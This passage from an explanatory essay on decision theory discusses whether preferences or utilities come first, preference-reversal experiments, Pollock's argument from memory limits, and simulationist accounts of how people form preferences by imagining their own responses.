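| Raise her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Keep it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

She can't influence the past or the laws, and raising her arm is better by $9 in each column, so under standard causal theory she should raise it. But she loses $1 if she raises her arm, because D must then be false, and wins $1 if she keeps it down, because D must then be true. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that she should keep it down.

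Kment proposes a theory that combines the two approaches. The agent evaluates each act evidentially on the assumption that facts she cannot influence determine what she will do, and causally on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the two values, weighted by how likely she considers each assumption. The person deciding whether to raise her arm is certain of the first assumption, so she should follow the evidential calculation and keep her arm down. Kment agrees with standard causal theory about some versions of Newcomb's problem but not others. He therefore has to reject the dominance argument as a general rule, and he replaces it with a restricted one. He leaves open whether his theory can handle several other apparent counterexamples to causal decision theory.

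## Whether preferences or utilities come first

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Ramsey and Savage all derived utilities from preferences in their proofs, but the order in a person's mind may be different. The woman might prefer the job abroad because of how much she wants each of its possible outcomes and how likely she thinks each one is. Or she might simply prefer it, and the figure of 0.65 might only be an observer's way of recording that preference.

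### Utility as a summary of choice

Economists once thought that utility came first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and prefer one thing to another because it gives them more pleasure. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should limit themselves to comparisons, and preference became the basic notion. When von Neumann and Morgenstern brought numerical utilities back in 1944, they built them to fit preferences, not to measure pleasure.

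In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preferences by choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". By his definition, the woman prefers going over staying if she goes when she could have stayed, whatever she thinks or feels. Most economists did not adopt this definition, and he may later have changed his mind.

Milton Friedman and Savage took a related position in 1948, which Moscati (2023) quotes in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*. They held that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They thought economists should judge the theory by how well it accounts for choices, not by whether people report doing such calculations or whether psychologists can find any sign of them.

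Moscati points out that Bernoulli and von Neumann and Morgenstern describe different ways of deciding. In Bernoulli's, the woman calculates the expected utility of each act and picks the act whose expected utility is higher. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's, she ranks the available lotteries and picks the top one, and utilities play no part in her decision. Her ranking has to obey the axioms over every possible lottery, which Moscati considers just as unrealistic as calculating expected utilities.

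Moscati thinks that the theory's rivals have the same problem. They include prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses separately and distort the probabilities, and models in which people follow simple rules of thumb. Supporters usually present these models as accounts of what goes on in people's minds, but Moscati argues that people could not carry out the procedures in them either, even unconsciously. He would still keep words like "utility" and "preference", because even a fictional mechanism can help to explain choices.

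### Deliberating and justifying

On the realist reading, credences and utilities are attitudes the woman really has. They cause her choice, and she can consult them when making it. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, contrasts a "preference-first" conception of decision theory with a "deliberative" one. The difference shows when somebody asks her for reasons.

Suppose her brother asks why she prefers to go. On the preference-first conception, she has her utilities only because of her preferences, so she cannot cite the utilities to support them. She can say only that she prefers going. On the deliberative conception, she can answer that she thinks success fairly likely and wants it much more than she wants life at home. She can use the same credences and utilities to make her choice and to defend it afterwards. Pettigrew observes that people who have to justify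 a preference do not fall silent, and he takes this to show that both tasks belong to decision theory.

A preference-first theorist can still use one preference to support another. The woman would swap life at home for a bag with 60 winning balls and the moderate job for a bag with 50. Given her probabilities and the axioms, these preferences commit her to going. She can explain this to her brother while treating utilities as only a summary of her preferences. If he then asks why she would need 60 balls to give up her life at home, the preference-first theorist has no further explanation, but the realist can point to how much she wants each outcome.

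### From a representation to a state of mind

Some philosophers have hoped that the representation theorems could support the realist reading by showing exactly what credences and utilities are. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that the theorems cannot do this.

1. A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, they match the preferences of a possible person who maximizes expected utility with particular credences and utilities.
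2. It does not follow that she is such a person.
3. To conclude that she has those credences and utilities, one needs a further assumption that links the numbers to her mind.
4. If the assumption is an empirical claim about people, the evidence does not support it.
5. If the assumption is a definition, it tells us nothing about the beliefs and desires we were asking about.

They illustrate the second step with a cash machine, which one can represent as a bank teller who never tires. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes starts out maximizing expected utility, then acquires all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his own preferences. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same credences and utilities as before, which no longer describe him correctly.

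Meacham and Weisberg support the last two steps by going through five versions of the linking assumption.

| Version | Linking assumption | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | People obey the axioms, and the numbers describe their beliefs and desires | People regularly violate the axioms |
| Approximate | People roughly obey them, and the numbers are roughly right | Rival theories fit better, and the rough truths that remain are common sense |
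| Modal | If someone did obey them, the numbers would be right | Nobody has studied such a person, so there is no evidence |
| Stipulative | "Utility" just means the number in the theorem | There is no reason to think this number has to do with desire |
| Explicative | The number is a precise replacement for the everyday notion of desire | Most people violate the axioms, so the replacement would not apply to them |

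Their evidence against the actual version includes the Allais choices and some everyday behaviour. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. One could reply that these shoppers enjoy a bargain and that $10 off groceries feels like a better one. But if every passing impulse counts towards utility, then utility is just whatever part of a preference belief doesn't explain, and the claim that people maximize it becomes empty.

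Jeffrey tried to fit weakness of will into the theory by suggesting that a dieter who eats a cake prefers to eat it but would prefer not to have this preference. Meacham and Weisberg object that the dieter would then be doing what has most value for him, all things considered, so there would be nothing to criticize.

The stipulative version avoids such counterexamples, but it makes the advice to maximize expected utility pointless. If "utility" means the number in the theorem, then anyone who has utilities already maximizes expected utility by definition.

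A common argument for maximizing expected utility has the same gap. Its premise is that people's preferences ought to obey the axioms, and its conclusion is that people ought to maximize expected utility. Suppose Jones wants nothing more than to drink the old whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. His behaviour may fit a puritan's utilities. The argument therefore gives him no reason to drink the whisky, unless one adds that the utilities that fit his preferences must be his own.

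The philosopher David Christensen tried to repair the argument by adding a norm that someone who is more confident of one event than of another ought to prefer staking a prize on the first. He thought that, given preferences that obey the axioms, only the probabilities in the theorem would satisfy this norm. Meacham and Weisberg reply that any other numbers that rank the events in the same order satisfy it too. For example, each probability *p* below 1 can be replaced with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2. The woman's credence of 0.8 that the post suits her then becomes 3, and her credence of 0.2 that it doesn't becomes −0.75. She would still prefer to stake a prize on the likelier event, but these numbers are not probabilities.

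Lyle Zynda accepts this and concludes that only the order of a person's credences is real. Meacham and Weisberg answer that people can be much more confident of one thing than another, and that this difference explains, among other things, how long they hesitate before betting. The woman's decision gives another reason to reject Zynda's view. Credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 in her three outcomes have the same order as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but with them the expected utility of going would be 0.575, so she should stay at home.

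The argument succeeds against anyone who uses the theorems to define belief and desire, but it is weaker against the friend, who uses lotteries to measure them. The friend assumes that the woman wants the outcomes to some degree and that her answers about the bag reflect how much. This assumption may be wrong, for instance if she weights risks in Buchak's way, but the friend can look for signs of that. The argument also doesn't affect an economist who wants only a summary of choices. Meacham and Weisberg recommend a modest realism, the view that credence and utility are refinements of everyday notions and that psychologists still have to find out how they work.

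### Explaining a cup of coffee

Many philosophers favour the realist reading because they want decision theory to explain choices the way people ordinarily do, for example by saying that someone drank from the mug because she wanted coffee and believed there was coffee in it. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, shares this aim but argues that the behavioural reading serves it better.

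In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. A decision theorist has more trouble, because if the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", her preferences are inconsistent. To make them consistent, the outcomes must include the caffeine, the meeting, how good the tea is, whether the coffee is running out, and anything else that might change her choice.

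Joyce's test requires outcomes as detailed as these. Thoma uses this requirement against the realist, who has to say that she had in her mind a preference between two such outcomes. But she was half asleep in her kitchen and thought only of coffee. She acted on a broad attitude, her liking for the taste, and never formed an attitude to "coffee, on a day without a meeting, when there is enough milk, and so on".

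Even when people have such detailed preferences, citing them explains very little. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one trading card for another. If the child says "because I preferred it", we learn nothing. We want to know whether the new card is prettier, is more useful in the game, or completes a set. We can infer such broad attitudes from a pattern of choices, and to do so we only need to read preferences as choices. This reading also lets economists apply the theory to rats and pigeons without deciding what goes on in their minds.

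A realist could object that nobody would choose consistently without weighing everything up, and that an overall preference is the result of this weighing. Thoma replies that people might have learned or evolved to choose consistently without conscious weighing. She also cites a psychological model in which a person's attention moves at random from one aspect of an option to another. The person's evaluations of these aspects accumulate until they reach a threshold, and the person then chooses, possibly without ever having considered all the aspects together.

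These arguments are convincing for morning coffee, and Thoma suggests that much consumer behaviour is similar. They fit the woman's decision less well, because she has weeks to think about the job and may well form an attitude to "a moderate job without friends" before she chooses. She also wants advice, and she cannot get it from a record of her own choices when she has not yet made this one. Thoma does draw attention to how a person forms a preference between whole futures from broad attitudes to friends, salary or home, which the theorems leave out.

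### What a mind could store

In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock approaches the same problem through the limits of memory, considering what any agent that makes plans, human or artificial, would have to store to evaluate them.

Suppose 300 features are enough to describe the world and each is either present or absent. There are then 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock compares this with an estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. No agent could store a ranking of so many states.

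The ranking can leave out whatever the agent doesn't care about. If the woman is indifferent to the colour of her front door, she can rank "a good salary and a blue door" level with "a good salary". But if 150 features matter to her, and she cares both about having and about lacking each one, there are 300 simple facts to combine, and Pollock counts 2³⁰⁰ combinations. His figure includes impossible ones, in which the same feature is both present and absent. Without these there are 3¹⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁷¹, because each feature can be present, absent or left open. That is still far too many to store, since Pollock cites an estimate that a human brain holds about 10⁹ bits.

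He proposes that agents store a number for each simple fact and add the numbers up. The woman then needs only 300 numbers to work out the value of any combination. A ranking of the simple facts would not be enough, because it would not show how far apart they are in value.

The value of a combination is not always the sum of the values of its parts. Pollock's example is a bowl of vanilla ice cream, which is much less enjoyable straight after a dill pickle. An agent can deal with this by storing the combination as an exception. Here are some made-up values.

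| Stored entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Vanilla ice cream | 5 |
| Dill pickle | 1 |
| Ice cream straight after a pickle | 2 |
| Sunshine | 3 |

Ice cream in the sunshine has no entry of its own, so its value is 5 + 3 = 8. Ice cream after a pickle would add up to 6, but it has its own entry of 2, so the agent uses that instead. Ice cream after a pickle in the sunshine is worth 2 + 3 = 5. If two exceptions overlap, the agent adds their values and subtracts the value of the part they share. For example, if A and B together are worth 7, B and C together 6, and B alone 2, then all three are worth 7 + 6 − 2 = 11.

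Pollock concludes that people compute their preferences from stored values instead of storing a preference ranking, so values come first. Ramsey and Savage had shown that preferences that satisfy certain axioms determine a numerical scale, but their results do not show whether anyone's mind contains the preferences or the scale. Pollock's argument is about minds, and it does not depend on anyone obeying the axioms.

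It does depend on additivity usually holding. Pollock defends additivity as a reasonable default, based on how people think about causes. If friends and a good salary each make the woman's life better, she may assume that each will still do so when she has both, until she learns otherwise. The pickle is an exception because it interferes with how ice cream gives pleasure.

Exceptions are probably common in a choice like hers. A high salary is worth less to someone with no free time, and living near her parents matters more if they are ill. But the scheme can accommodate many such exceptions. With 150 features there are 11,175 pairs, each with four combinations of presence and absence, so even if every pair needed its own entries, there would be 44,700. If every group of four features needed its own, there would be more than 300 million entries, which at a few bits each would exceed Pollock's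 estimate of the brain's capacity. So his argument allows features to interact in twos and threes, as long as larger groups seldom have effects of their own.

A more serious weakness is that an agent could store something compact other than additive numbers. She could list the 150 features in order of importance and choose whichever option is better on the first feature where the options differ. That takes 150 entries and no numbers. People who followed this rule strictly would never let several small advantages outweigh one large one, which most people sometimes do, so the rule probably doesn't fully explain how people choose. But it shows that Pollock's conclusion that a person must compute most of her preferences from something smaller than a ranking is better established than his conclusion that she computes them from additive values.

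### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

If people had a fixed set of preferences or utilities, then any sound way of asking about them should give the same answer, apart from random error. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs such as these:

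- the P bet, with a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1
- the $ bet, with a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the P bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet.

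The second experiment used 49 pairs and asked for the highest price people would pay to play each bet. In the third, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones. After a student named a selling price, a roulette wheel determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise he played it. This gave students a reason to state what each bet was really worth to them. If a bet is worth 400 points to a student and he asks for 550, he has to keep it when the offer is 500, even though he would prefer the 500.

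Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 volunteers gambled with their own money against a professional dealer (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). The table shows how often the prices people put on bets contradicted their choices between them.

| Experiment | People | Price | Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher | Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher |
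|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, imaginary money | 173 | selling | 83% | 6% |
| Second, imaginary money | 66 | buying | 51% | 27% |
| Third, real money | 14 | selling | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas, favourable bets | 44 | selling | 81% | 10% |

If people had just been careless or indifferent, the figures in the last two columns should have been closer. In the first experiment, the students also rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose, and their ratings were as high for choices they later contradicted as for the others.

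Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that pricing and choosing are different mental tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. This makes the $ bet, with its large prize, look valuable. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment supports this account. The more the $ bet's prize exceeded the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize made no difference to how many chose it. The amounts people could lose strongly affected their choices but not their prices.

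The players in Las Vegas might have asked high prices to gain by it, or to keep their bets and play them. The experiment therefore included unfavourable bets, which players could pay the dealer to take away. Anyone eager to play would have offered little to get rid of the $ bet, which had a large possible loss. But players chose the $ bet from an unfavourable pair 112 times, and in 85 of those cases (76%) they later paid more to avoid it than to avoid the P bet. They seem to have started from the amount they could lose when setting these prices. These figures leave out about a third of the unfavourable pairs, mostly because the player had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other.

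A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records an interview with one student after his session. He had chosen a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points three times, yet he priced the first bet at 400 each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, and he said yes. If he would trade at such prices in both directions, someone could sell him the second bet for 550, let him exchange it for the first, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer and with neither bet.

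David Grether and Charles Plott brought these reversals to the attention of fellow economists in 1979, and researchers have reproduced them many times since. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the lotteries being played before they chose and set prices. This reduced the usual reversals, and the people who chose the P bet now asked more for it on average than for the $ bet. But the usual reversals were still more frequent than the opposite ones.

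Meacham and Weisberg cite the reversals as evidence that people violate transitivity. The student's answers do form a circle, since he considers the second bet as good as about 550 points, 550 points better than 400, 400 points as good as the first bet, and the first bet better than the second. However, *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* reports that intransitive choice is not the main cause of the reversals. People's choices were highly consistent with one another, and so were their valuations. The conflict arose between choosing and valuing, which seemed to involve very different mental processes.

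Two standard methods of measuring utility can conflict similarly. In the certainty-equivalent method, the lottery is fixed and the person names a guaranteed outcome that is just as good. If the woman considers €400 as good as an even chance of €1,000 or nothing, then €400 has a utility of 0.5 on a scale where nothing is 0 and €1,000 is 1. In the probability-equivalent method, which the friend used with the bag of balls, the guaranteed outcome is fixed and the woman names the chance of winning that makes the lottery just as good. For a guaranteed €400, she should again say 0.5. If she says 0.6, then €400 has a utility of 0.5 by one method and 0.6 by the other. John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker compared the two methods in the 1980s and found that they often gave different results.

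By the friend's measurements, going had an expected utility of 0.65 and staying had 0.6, so a different method of measurement could reverse the advice by changing the woman's answers only slightly.

### Preferences made on request

Many psychologists conclude from such results that people often construct a preference only when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects which preference they construct. Thoma considers the evidence for this fairly solid, except for preferences between very broadly described things, such as coffee and tea.

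The reversals alone do not prove that people construct their preferences when asked. People may have settled preferences that they express accurately when choosing and inaccurately when naming a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves wrote that people under strain fall back on strategies that do an injustice to their underlying values, which implies that they have such values. Kim and Hoffman found that watching the lotteries played brought people's prices closer to their choices, which fits both explanations. Watching could help people express settled preferences more accurately, or it could give them better information for constructing a price.

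Pollock's argument gives a separate reason to think that people construct preferences. Nobody can store a preference between every two possible futures, so people must work out most of their preferences when they need them. They may also leave many comparisons unmade. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has to choose one of five objects prefers the first to all the others, so she doesn't need to rank the other four. Suppose she later has to rank two of them. If reflection could lead her to only one answer, it is natural to say that she discovers her preference. If it could equally well have led her to either answer, she forms a new preference.

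The construction of preferences causes difficulties for both readings of the theorems. Samuelson's definition identifies preferences with choices, and a player in Las Vegas who named a price for a bet was making a choice, since the price determined whether he kept the bet. His choices give one ranking when he picks from a pair and another when he sets prices, so no single set of utilities summarizes both. The economist could count the method of asking as part of each option, but then he could not use choices under one method to predict choices under the other. For the realist, a measured utility might reflect the method more than the person's desires.

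When the woman told the friend that the moderate job was worth 50 winning balls, she may have been working this out for the first time. In that case, the number is only as reliable as what she based it on. If she has stored values for the separate features of the job, as Pollock supposes, she could have added them up. She knows how much she enjoys interesting work and how much she misses her parents when she travels. But she has never lived abroad, and she may have no stored value for spending most of her evenings alone in a city where she knows nobody.

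## Forming preferences by imagining one's own responses

If the woman has no stored value for evenings alone in a strange city, she can try to find one by imagining such an evening. She pictures coming home at seven, cooking for one and leaving the radio on for company, and her heart sinks. She concludes that being alone would bother her more than she had supposed. On the simulationist account of preference, people form or discover many of their preferences like this, especially when they face something new. The process has five steps:

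1. She imagines an outcome, such as the moderate job without friends.
2. She lets it unfold in her mind with herself in it, from Monday morning to the empty weekend.
3. She registers a response. It may be a feeling, a judgement, or a choice such as looking up flights home.
4. She infers from the response how much she likes the outcome, or comes to like or dislike it because of the response.
5. She does the same for life at home and compares the two, which gives her a preference.

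Paul, McCoy and Ullman state this view most clearly in *Modal Prospection*. They also surveyed people about far-fetched life choices, and they doubt that people usually approach such a choice by listing their preferences and deducing what to do. In a novel situation, they think, people may well start by imagining themselves in each future, then infer their preferences from how they would respond. Someone who has been in a similar situation can recall how she responded then. Either way, she learns about herself partly as she learns about others, by noticing what she does or would do.

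Their main evidence is that people know less about their own minds than they suppose. In a well-known experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose between four identical stockings, and the later they looked at one, the more likely they were to choose it. None of the eighty reasons they gave mentioned the order, and only one person agreed, when asked, that it could have had an effect. This shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something, which is different from being wrong about what they prefer. But it also raises a problem for simulation, because if order can influence a choice between real stockings without anyone noticing, the order in which the woman imagines her two futures may influence how she responds to them.

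Paul and colleagues do not claim that people always simulate. Someone can judge that a falling glass will break by picturing the fall, or by reasoning that the glass is fragile. Likewise, the woman could turn down a job in a very hot city because she knows she can't bear heat, without imagining living there.

### Running a mind and predicting one

The word "simulationist" usually refers to a theory of how people understand other minds. In 1986 the philosopher Robert Gordon proposed that we predict what others will do by pretending to be in their situation and deciding what to do. Alvin Goldman developed a related view from 1989. In his account, a chess player predicts her opponent's move by feeding his supposed beliefs and aims into her own decision-making system. She then attributes the resulting decision to him instead of acting on it. Gordon also applied the idea to predicting one's own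 behavior. To find out what she would do if she heard footsteps in the basement, a person can pretend that she hears them now and see what she decides.

The main alternative is that people predict one another with an intuitive theory in which hidden beliefs and desires cause visible actions. Paul and colleagues start from this alternative, and by "simulation" they mean letting a situation develop in the mind according to such a theory. They compare this kind of simulation with intuitive physics. Some cognitive scientists think people have a mental physics engine that is fast and approximate, like the software in computer games. People can run it forwards to predict that a dropped glass will break, or reason backwards with it to work out how heavy two objects are after watching them collide.

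A similar mechanism could predict people's actions and suggest what they prefer. If a man prefers films to opera and has beliefs about which films are showing, it predicts that he will go to the cinema. If he went to the cinema, it suggests that he prefers films. Paul and colleagues propose that a person may also have a "self simulator". When she judges that she would choose a red pill over a blue one, she may be predicting her choice from beliefs about her own values, without necessarily using the system that would make the real choice.

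Inferring preferences from imagined responses can be circular, as the comparison with physics shows. Someone who watches two real balls collide can learn about their masses, because the collision doesn't depend on what she believes about them. If she only imagines the collision, she has to assume the masses, and reasoning backwards will just give her back the masses she assumed. Similarly, suppose the woman predicts that she would fly home at Christmas and never go back, and bases this prediction on her belief that she values her family above her career. She can't then treat the prediction as evidence for that belief.

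One reply is that she may have beliefs about herself that she can use but not state, much as people can predict how a glass will fall without knowing any mechanics. The simulation would then make this implicit knowledge explicit. Another reply is that imagining the evening alone may engage her actual emotions. Her sinking heart would then be new evidence, because her beliefs about her values did not produce it. The claim that people *discover* preferences by simulating is therefore easier to defend if the simulation uses at least some of their own mental processes.

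In Goldman's approach, as Paul and colleagues describe it, a person who simulates a future self by running her own decision system must first generate the preferences that this self would start with. So this kind of simulation can't be the source of all her preferences. It could still use her wishes for company, sleep and interesting work to form a preference between two whole futures she had never compared. Paul and colleagues think it is too early to say which kind of simulation people use in such choices, and they allow that there may be more than one.

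### Whose response it is

Imagining one's own response to an outcome doesn't settle a preference when the imagined self and the present self respond differently. For example, a sober man deciding whether to go to a party might imagine himself there at midnight, drunk and singing. His imagined self is delighted, but he winces at the scene. Advising him to follow his simulated response wouldn't help him decide, because it doesn't specify which of the two responses to follow.

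In *Deliberative Imagination*, Vogt (2026) uses the term "Imagination Test" for imagining possible choices to find out whether one would like them. She describes three ways an imagined scenario can acquire a positive or negative value.

| Model | What happens | Vogt's example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective feedback | Imagining the scene makes the agent feel something now | Someone recoils from the thought of being married to a particular person |
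| Valence ascription | No feeling comes, so the agent gathers information until she can judge the scene good or bad | A student has to pick a philosophy course and has no idea which would be enjoyable |
| Imagined valence | The liking or disliking is part of what the agent imagines | Someone wonders whether she would enjoy being rich after a lottery win, or be bored |

In the first two rows, the person imagining actually has the response, while in the last she only attributes it to her imagined self. Vogt thinks each model fits some cases. The man's wince is an example of affective feedback, and the singer's delight is an example of imagined valence.

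Which response he should trust depends on what he wants to know. The delight is a better guide to whether he would have a good time, since he won't be sober by midnight, but the wince is more relevant if he is asking whether he wants to be someone who gets drunk before a working day. In a similar case from Vogt, a woman imagines having told a lie and immediately thinks that she does not want to be that person.

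Expected utility theory suggests a way to use both reactions. The man's utilities should match his present attitude, but if he cares how he would feel at the party, that feeling is part of the outcome. He should therefore ask how he now regards an evening on which he sings badly and enjoys it. If he notices only his wince, he may have left out the enjoyment. If he simply adopts the singer's delight, he is judging the evening by standards that differ from his present ones.

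Even a clear feeling may not settle the choice. Vogt describes a person with toothache who shudders at the thought of the dentist. The shudder is probably a reliable sign that the visit will be unpleasant, but the person should presumably go anyway.

Simulations also differ in point of view. Paul and colleagues distinguish seeing a situation through one's own eyes from watching oneself in it as an observer would. Through her own eyes, the woman's evening abroad is long and quiet. From across the street, she sees someone reading by a lamp in a foreign city, and it looks like the independent life she has always admired. The point of view does not determine whose response she registers. Watching from the street, she can still attribute loneliness to the person at the window, and from inside the flat she can still feel proud of herself for having gone.

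Paul and colleagues think researchers do not yet know whether the two points of view lead people to different judgements. Vogt gives neither priority. She describes people moving between several points of view, including those of other people and their own at the end of their lives, and considers this a sensible way to cope with futures that are hard to imagine.

### What imagining does to a preference

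Suppose that after imagining the evening alone, the woman prefers life at home to the moderate job without friends. "She got this preference by simulating" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Simulation revealed the preference | She had it before she imagined anything, though she may not have known |
| Simulation caused it | She did not have it before, and imagining the evening produced it |
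| Simulation justifies it | Her response gives her a reason for it, however it arose |
| Simulation is what having it consists in | To prefer home just is to respond more favourably to home when she imagines both, or to be disposed to |

Writers on the subject often move between saying that people discover their preferences by imagining their own responses and saying that people form them that way. Paul and colleagues mostly write about discovering preferences, but they also write about forming them, and in a note they consider whether the mental states resulting from a simulation determine what a person prefers.

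The cause of a preference can differ from its justification. If the woman watched a sad film an hour earlier, her low mood may have made her prefer to stay at home. That may be a real preference that guides her choice, but the film gives her no reason for it. Or she may have decided to stay at home months ago, out of habit, and imagine the evening only when her brother asks her to explain. The simulation then can't have caused her preference, though it may justify it.

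It is harder to tell whether simulation reveals a preference or causes it, because she would notice the same thing in both cases. If it reveals one, imagining the evening again next week should produce a similar response, and that response should agree with other signs, such as how she has behaved on long trips alone. If her answer changes with her mood or with the order in which she imagines the two futures, she is probably forming a preference each time. This is quite likely for a choice as unfamiliar as hers, given the evidence that people often construct preferences when asked for them.

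The claim that preferring consists in responding is the hardest to defend. The person with toothache may shudder more at the thought of the dentist's chair than at another evening of pain, and still prefer to go because he knows the tooth will get worse. A defender could say that the patient has imagined too little, and that picturing the whole following month would make the dentist more attractive. Perhaps it would, but he doesn't need to picture the month to prefer going.

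### How much deciding works this way

In a 2007 article, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson wrote that when people simulate future events, they "preview" the events and "prefeel" their pleasures and pains. A person then uses what she feels while imagining an event to predict how she would feel if it took place. Gilbert and Wilson thought that the brain uses simulation to find out what it already knows, so they held a version of the claim that simulation reveals what is already there. But a prefeeling can mislead, as it would if the sober man inferred from his wince that he was going to have a bad time.

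In a 2016 article, the philosopher Bence Nanay argued more broadly that people decide between two actions by imagining themselves in the situation each would lead to and comparing what they imagine. They also have to imagine who they will be by then. He criticizes the model in which an agent estimates how likely each action is to satisfy her desires. He thinks it makes deciding too intellectual, since beliefs and desires are unlikely to be involved when people tie their shoelaces.

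In the article, Nanay wrote that decisions need such an episode of imagining in addition to beliefs and desires. When a commenter asked whether he meant all decisions, he said no and gave a counterexample. A shopper can buy one packet of 56 Oreo cookies for 9.99 or two packets of 27 for 4.99 each. Without imagining anything, the shopper can work out that the large packet contains two more cookies than the two small ones together and costs a cent more. Nanay still held that most decisions that really matter involve comparing imagined outcomes.

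A case from the same discussion shows how hard this is to check. Someone at a conference wants coffee, but the next session starts in ten minutes and the café is five minutes away. The commenter who proposed the case thought the arithmetic was enough to rule out the coffee. Nanay reported that he would imagine waiting in the queue, creeping in late without spilling anything, and nodding off if he had stayed. He called his own introspection "very unreliable", and neither man had other evidence. Some people may imagine the outcomes when making this choice while others only do the arithmetic.

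A comment signed Laurie, evidently by L. A. Paul, proposed a wider category of "prospective cognitive modeling", which includes conscious imagining but does not require it. Nanay readily accepted this because he does not think imagination is a single thing. The wider category includes people who assess futures without picturing them, but it also makes the account harder to test. If any way of assessing a possible future counts, the shopper with the cookies might count too, and the account would no longer differ from the belief-desire model.

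The other comment, signed Chandra, gave a reason why picturing might be needed. Feelings are the brain's main way of registering value, he suggested, and the systems that produce them work on perceptions, as when someone sees a snake and is afraid. To evaluate something that has not happened, these systems need something that resembles a perception. If he is right, the woman could believe that she would be alone every evening and feel little about it until she pictured the flat. His hypothesis covers only responses that are feelings, so it doesn't apply to a student who judges a course promising after reading the syllabus.

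Conviction Narrative Theory, developed by Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett, extends the idea to choices for which nobody can list the outcomes or assign probabilities. In this theory, people adopt a story that seems to make sense of their situation, use it to imagine how things could go, and choose according to how they feel about the futures they imagine. The woman might tell herself that her career has stalled because she always played safe, and that people in her position turn things around by going abroad. *Modal Prospection* describes how people learn what they want, which is compatible with weighing outcomes by probability afterwards, whereas in Conviction Narrative Theory the story largely replaces probabilities.

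Enz and Tamir (2023), in *Simulation does not just inform choice, it changes choice*, accept that feelings about imagined futures influence choice but argue that this is only part of the effect. Imagining a future also makes it seem more plausible and come to mind more easily than the alternatives. They propose that this alone makes people favour the option they have imagined. If they are right, a woman who often pictures taking a job abroad but never pictures staying would become more inclined to go, even if her feelings about the job were lukewarm. Her inclination would then be a poor measure of how much she likes either future.

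### Desires that answer to likings

Pollock, who argued that people compute preferences from stored values, also asked where those values come from. He thought they could not come from desires, because desires can be mistaken. In his example, a woman longs to travel abroad, believing she would enjoy it. When she goes, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and she is frightened to be among strangers whose language she can't speak. Her desire disappears, and Pollock thinks it would be irrational for her to keep it.

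She made two kinds of mistake. When she imagined travelling, she left out the cramped flights and the jet lag. She did imagine the food, but she was wrong about whether she would like it. A more detailed simulation would have corrected the first mistake but might not have corrected the second, because a person can picture a dish accurately and still respond differently when she eats it.

Liking a kind of thing can be mistaken too. Pollock imagines that the woman keeps travelling for years without enjoying any of it, yet tells anyone who asks that she really likes foreign travel. In one sense she does, since she has a favourable attitude to it, but that attitude does not fit her experience. In his view, how much she likes her situation while she is in it corrects both the desire and the general liking. He calls this "situation-liking" and describes it as a feeling with no particular object,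 similar to being in a good or bad mood.

Imagination lets us estimate this feeling in advance. Pollock writes that we evaluate a possible course of events by imagining it, asking ourselves how much we would like or dislike it, and introspecting the answer. A hungry person thinking of making a sandwich imagines the hunger, the slight effort of going to the kitchen and the pleasure of eating, and ignores everything else happening at the time. On this view, an imagined response is evidence of how much we would like the events if they happened, and our actual response can show that it was wrong. Pollock's theory therefore supports the claims that simulation can reveal and justify preferences, but it does not fit the claim that preferences consist in simulated responses.

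He corrects the feeling by asking how much a person would like her situation if she knew the truth about it. A machine could make him very content by convincing him that he had found a unified theory of physics, but he wants to actually find it. Similarly, if the woman with the job offer imagines a version of herself who is happy at work because she doesn't know that the firm cheats its customers, that happiness should not raise the value of the job.

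Pollock admits that desire and expected liking can differ. He knows he always enjoys skiing when he goes, but that doesn't make him want to go. He regards this as a small irrationality of his own. It is also a problem for the simulationist account as a description of people, because a favourable response may not lead to a preference.

### Decision, predicted, experienced and remembered utility

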